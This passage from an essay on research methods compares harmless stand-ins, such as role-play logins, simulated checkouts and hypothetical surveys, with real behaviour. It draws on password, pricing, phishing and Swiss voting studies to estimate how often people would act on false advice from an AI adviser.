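Even well-measured errors may not apply to harmful advice. A careful traveller who checks a suggested phone number against the airline's website will call it if it's correct but not if it's false. So the groups that s and q describe, those who would act and those who wouldn't, contain different people when the advice is false.

Feeling safe in a study can raise q when the advice is risky, but it has little effect when people have little to lose whether the action is real or a stand-in. If q is 0.15 for safe advice but 0.25 for risky advice, the 30% stand-in rate corresponds to a real rate of about 8% for risky advice, not the 20% that the safe-advice q would give.

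To check for this problem without harming anyone, testers can measure q for real purchases at several prices, such as £1, £5 and £15, giving correct advice each time. If q rises with the price, it is probably higher still for a mistake that could cost hundreds of pounds. That would show which way the corrected figure is likely to be wrong, though it wouldn't give a precise value.

### Other people's passwords and one's own

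The errors in the refund-line example are invented. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) made the closest measurement for login pages in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. They asked 67 customers of one bank, nearly all students, to do online banking tasks in a Harvard classroom. Some used their own accounts, and others played the role of a doctor and used a test account. The researchers told some of the role players that their character cared about security.

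Over three logins, participants saw increasingly clear signs of an attack. First the browser's lock symbol disappeared, then the personal picture the bank normally showed did too, and finally a full-page warning replaced the login page. The connection was secure throughout, and the software recorded whether people submitted a password but not the password itself.

Everyone whose response the researchers could verify entered a password without the lock symbol. Without the picture, all 35 role players did so, as did 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts. The groups differed clearly only at the warning page:

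| Group | Entered a password despite the warning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Role players | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Role players told about security | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| People using their own accounts | 8 of 22 | 36% |

The two role-playing groups together had a rate of 63%, against 36% for people whose own passwords seemed to be at risk. If the groups were comparable, the formula gives a minimum for q of (0.63 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.42, by assuming that everyone who would have risked their own password also risked the doctor's. This would mean that more than two-fifths of the people who would have protected their own account didn't protect an invented one.

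The study is small, however, and the 95% interval for the gap of about 26 points runs from roughly 1 to 52 points. When Schechter and colleagues combined the groups of role players, the role players and the people using their own accounts differed significantly in how many warning signs they ignored (p = 0.037). But the role players who heard nothing about security did not differ significantly from the people using their own accounts (p = 0.184), although these two groups had the most similar instructions.

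Three people in the own-account group also said they had entered a password at the warning page, but the software had no record of it. The researchers left them out. Counting them would put that group's rate between 32% and 44%.

The 36% isn't a real-world rate either. The setting may have made people feel safe, or being observed may have made them careful. Three other people refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, so the study lost some of the most cautious customers.

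Role play seems to affect behavior most when people have a reason to hesitate. When the lock symbol was missing, role players and people using their own accounts behaved identically. A confident wrong answer from an AI adviser gives people little reason to hesitate, so the gap between the two groups might be smaller than it was at the warning page. The gap would probably grow once a refund site asked for card details.

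Schechter and colleagues still see a use for role play in comparing security measures, as long as every group gets the same scenario. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *URL Inspection Tasks*, with 2,673 people who managed the mailbox of an invented employee. With an ordinary email program, 74% of the phishing emails succeeded, compared with 35% when participants first had to solve a small task about the link's address.

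The drop is good evidence that the tasks help, because everyone was playing a role. The 74% is much weaker evidence of how often employees fall for phishing in their own jobs. Even the drop may be too large if the tasks made people suspect the study was about phishing.

### What people say they would pay

Much more evidence exists on payments. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered 77 studies of ordinary consumer goods and services, which together had more than 20,000 observations of stated prices and more than 20,000 of real ones. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%. The gap was larger for more valuable products, possibly because people can name a price they couldn't afford.

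Results vary widely around the average. Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded two extreme results, including a study in which people said they would pay an average of $109 but paid $12. For public goods such as environmental protection, Fitzgerald cites estimates that people overstate their willingness to pay by between 35% and 200%.

A 21% gap in price can produce a much larger gap in the number of buyers. Suppose the most that people would really pay for the voltage converter is spread evenly between £0 and £20. At £15, 25% of them would buy it. If everyone overstates their limit by 21%, 38% say they would buy it, which is about 50% more people. In the formula, s is 1 and q is about 0.17.

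These figures apply best to a dummy checkout that participants know is simulated. Carrying out one randomly chosen decision should reduce the overstatement.

In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies to find what causes the bias and what reduces it. They report that several survey techniques reduced it, including warning people that answers to hypothetical questions tend to be too high, telling them that their answers may affect a real decision, and asking how certain they are. A tester can use these techniques in a questionnaire, but the warning would ruin a stand-in that is supposed to look real.

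Some experiments find no gap. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard tasks about risk, and people who earned money from their choices behaved much like those who didn't. This is reassuring about risk tasks, but such tasks include no false advice to check. Fitzgerald's argument also implies that similar average choices don't prove that two kinds of advice would have the same effects with and without real money.

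### Survey answers and real votes

The best comparison of hypothetical choices with real ones comes from Swiss citizenship votes. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used the same kinds of description in a 2014 survey of 1,979 people from those towns. The survey randomly varied seven details about the applicants, such as age, education and country of origin, and tested five ways of presenting them.

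In the best version, people saw two applicants side by side in a table and accepted or rejected each one. The survey's estimates of 21 effects, such as the effect of being Turkish rather than Dutch, were within 2 percentage points of those from the real votes on average, and off by 9 points at most. It almost exactly reproduced the biggest effect, a penalty of 15 to 19 points for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. But it predicted a rejection rate of about 21%, when the real rate was 37%.

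The survey therefore measured differences between applicants more accurately than overall rates, which is encouraging for testers who mainly want to compare two kinds of advice. But the result doesn't fit the formula if s and q are the same for all applicants. For a real rate of 37% to appear as 21%, s − q could be at most 0.57, and the penalty should have shrunk to about 9 to 11 points. It barely shrank, so the errors probably differed between applicants, or the people in the survey differed from the original voters. A tester who assumes that s and q are the same for every group could adjust a gap that was already accurate.

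The version that looked most like the leaflets, a paragraph about one applicant, was among the least accurate and showed almost none of the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. In it, 72% of people accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best version. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that accepting everybody shrinks any effect towards zero. They suspect that people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare.

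A stand-in has the same weakness if many participants click through it without thinking. Participants who would press "Pay" whatever the advice said raise the rate in both groups and give the tester no information about the difference between them.

The choice of participants mattered even more. When a version of the survey was given to students and staff at a university in Zurich, its estimate of one of the effects was off by 28 points. A tester who recruits only students can't assume that the students' s and q apply to everyone who asks a chatbot for a refund number.

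### How close each stand-in comes

The table ranks stand-ins from closest to furthest from the real act. The order is a judgement, because the measurements come from studies of passwords, prices, votes and phishing rather than false AI advice. "Measured" means that a study has compared or counted something relevant to the entry, even if s and q are unknown for that stand-in.

| Stand-in | What it leaves out | Likely error in the count | Basis |
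|---|---|---|---|
| Empty software package | The harm after installation | Too high, because software downloads it too | Measured: unused packages also get downloads |
| Login at the genuine site after a fake message | Mistakes on a criminal's imitation page | Slightly too high | Judgement |
| Refundable booking that the hotel honours | Missing the cancellation deadline | Too high if many would cancel later | Judgement |
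| Canary number with a recorded menu | A live person and a request for card details | Either direction | Judgement |
| Imitation login page | Proof that the password is real | Too high | Judgement |
| Dummy checkout that people believe is real | The bank's confirmation step and the loss of money | Too high | Judgement |
| Mock booking site | A real room and a later bill | Too high | Judgement |
| Login with invented details | Risk to the participant's own account | Too high | Measured: 63% against 36% (Schechter and colleagues) |
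| Checkout that people know is simulated | Any payment | Too high | Measured: stated prices 21% above real ones (Schmidt and Bijmolt) |
| Monitored link | Everything after the page opens | Too high if the harm comes later | Measured in phishing tests: fewer people submit details than click |
| "Call now" button that only records a tap | The call | Too high | Judgement |
| Question about what people would do | The act itself | Either direction | Measured: 21% against 37% rejected (Hainmueller and colleagues) |
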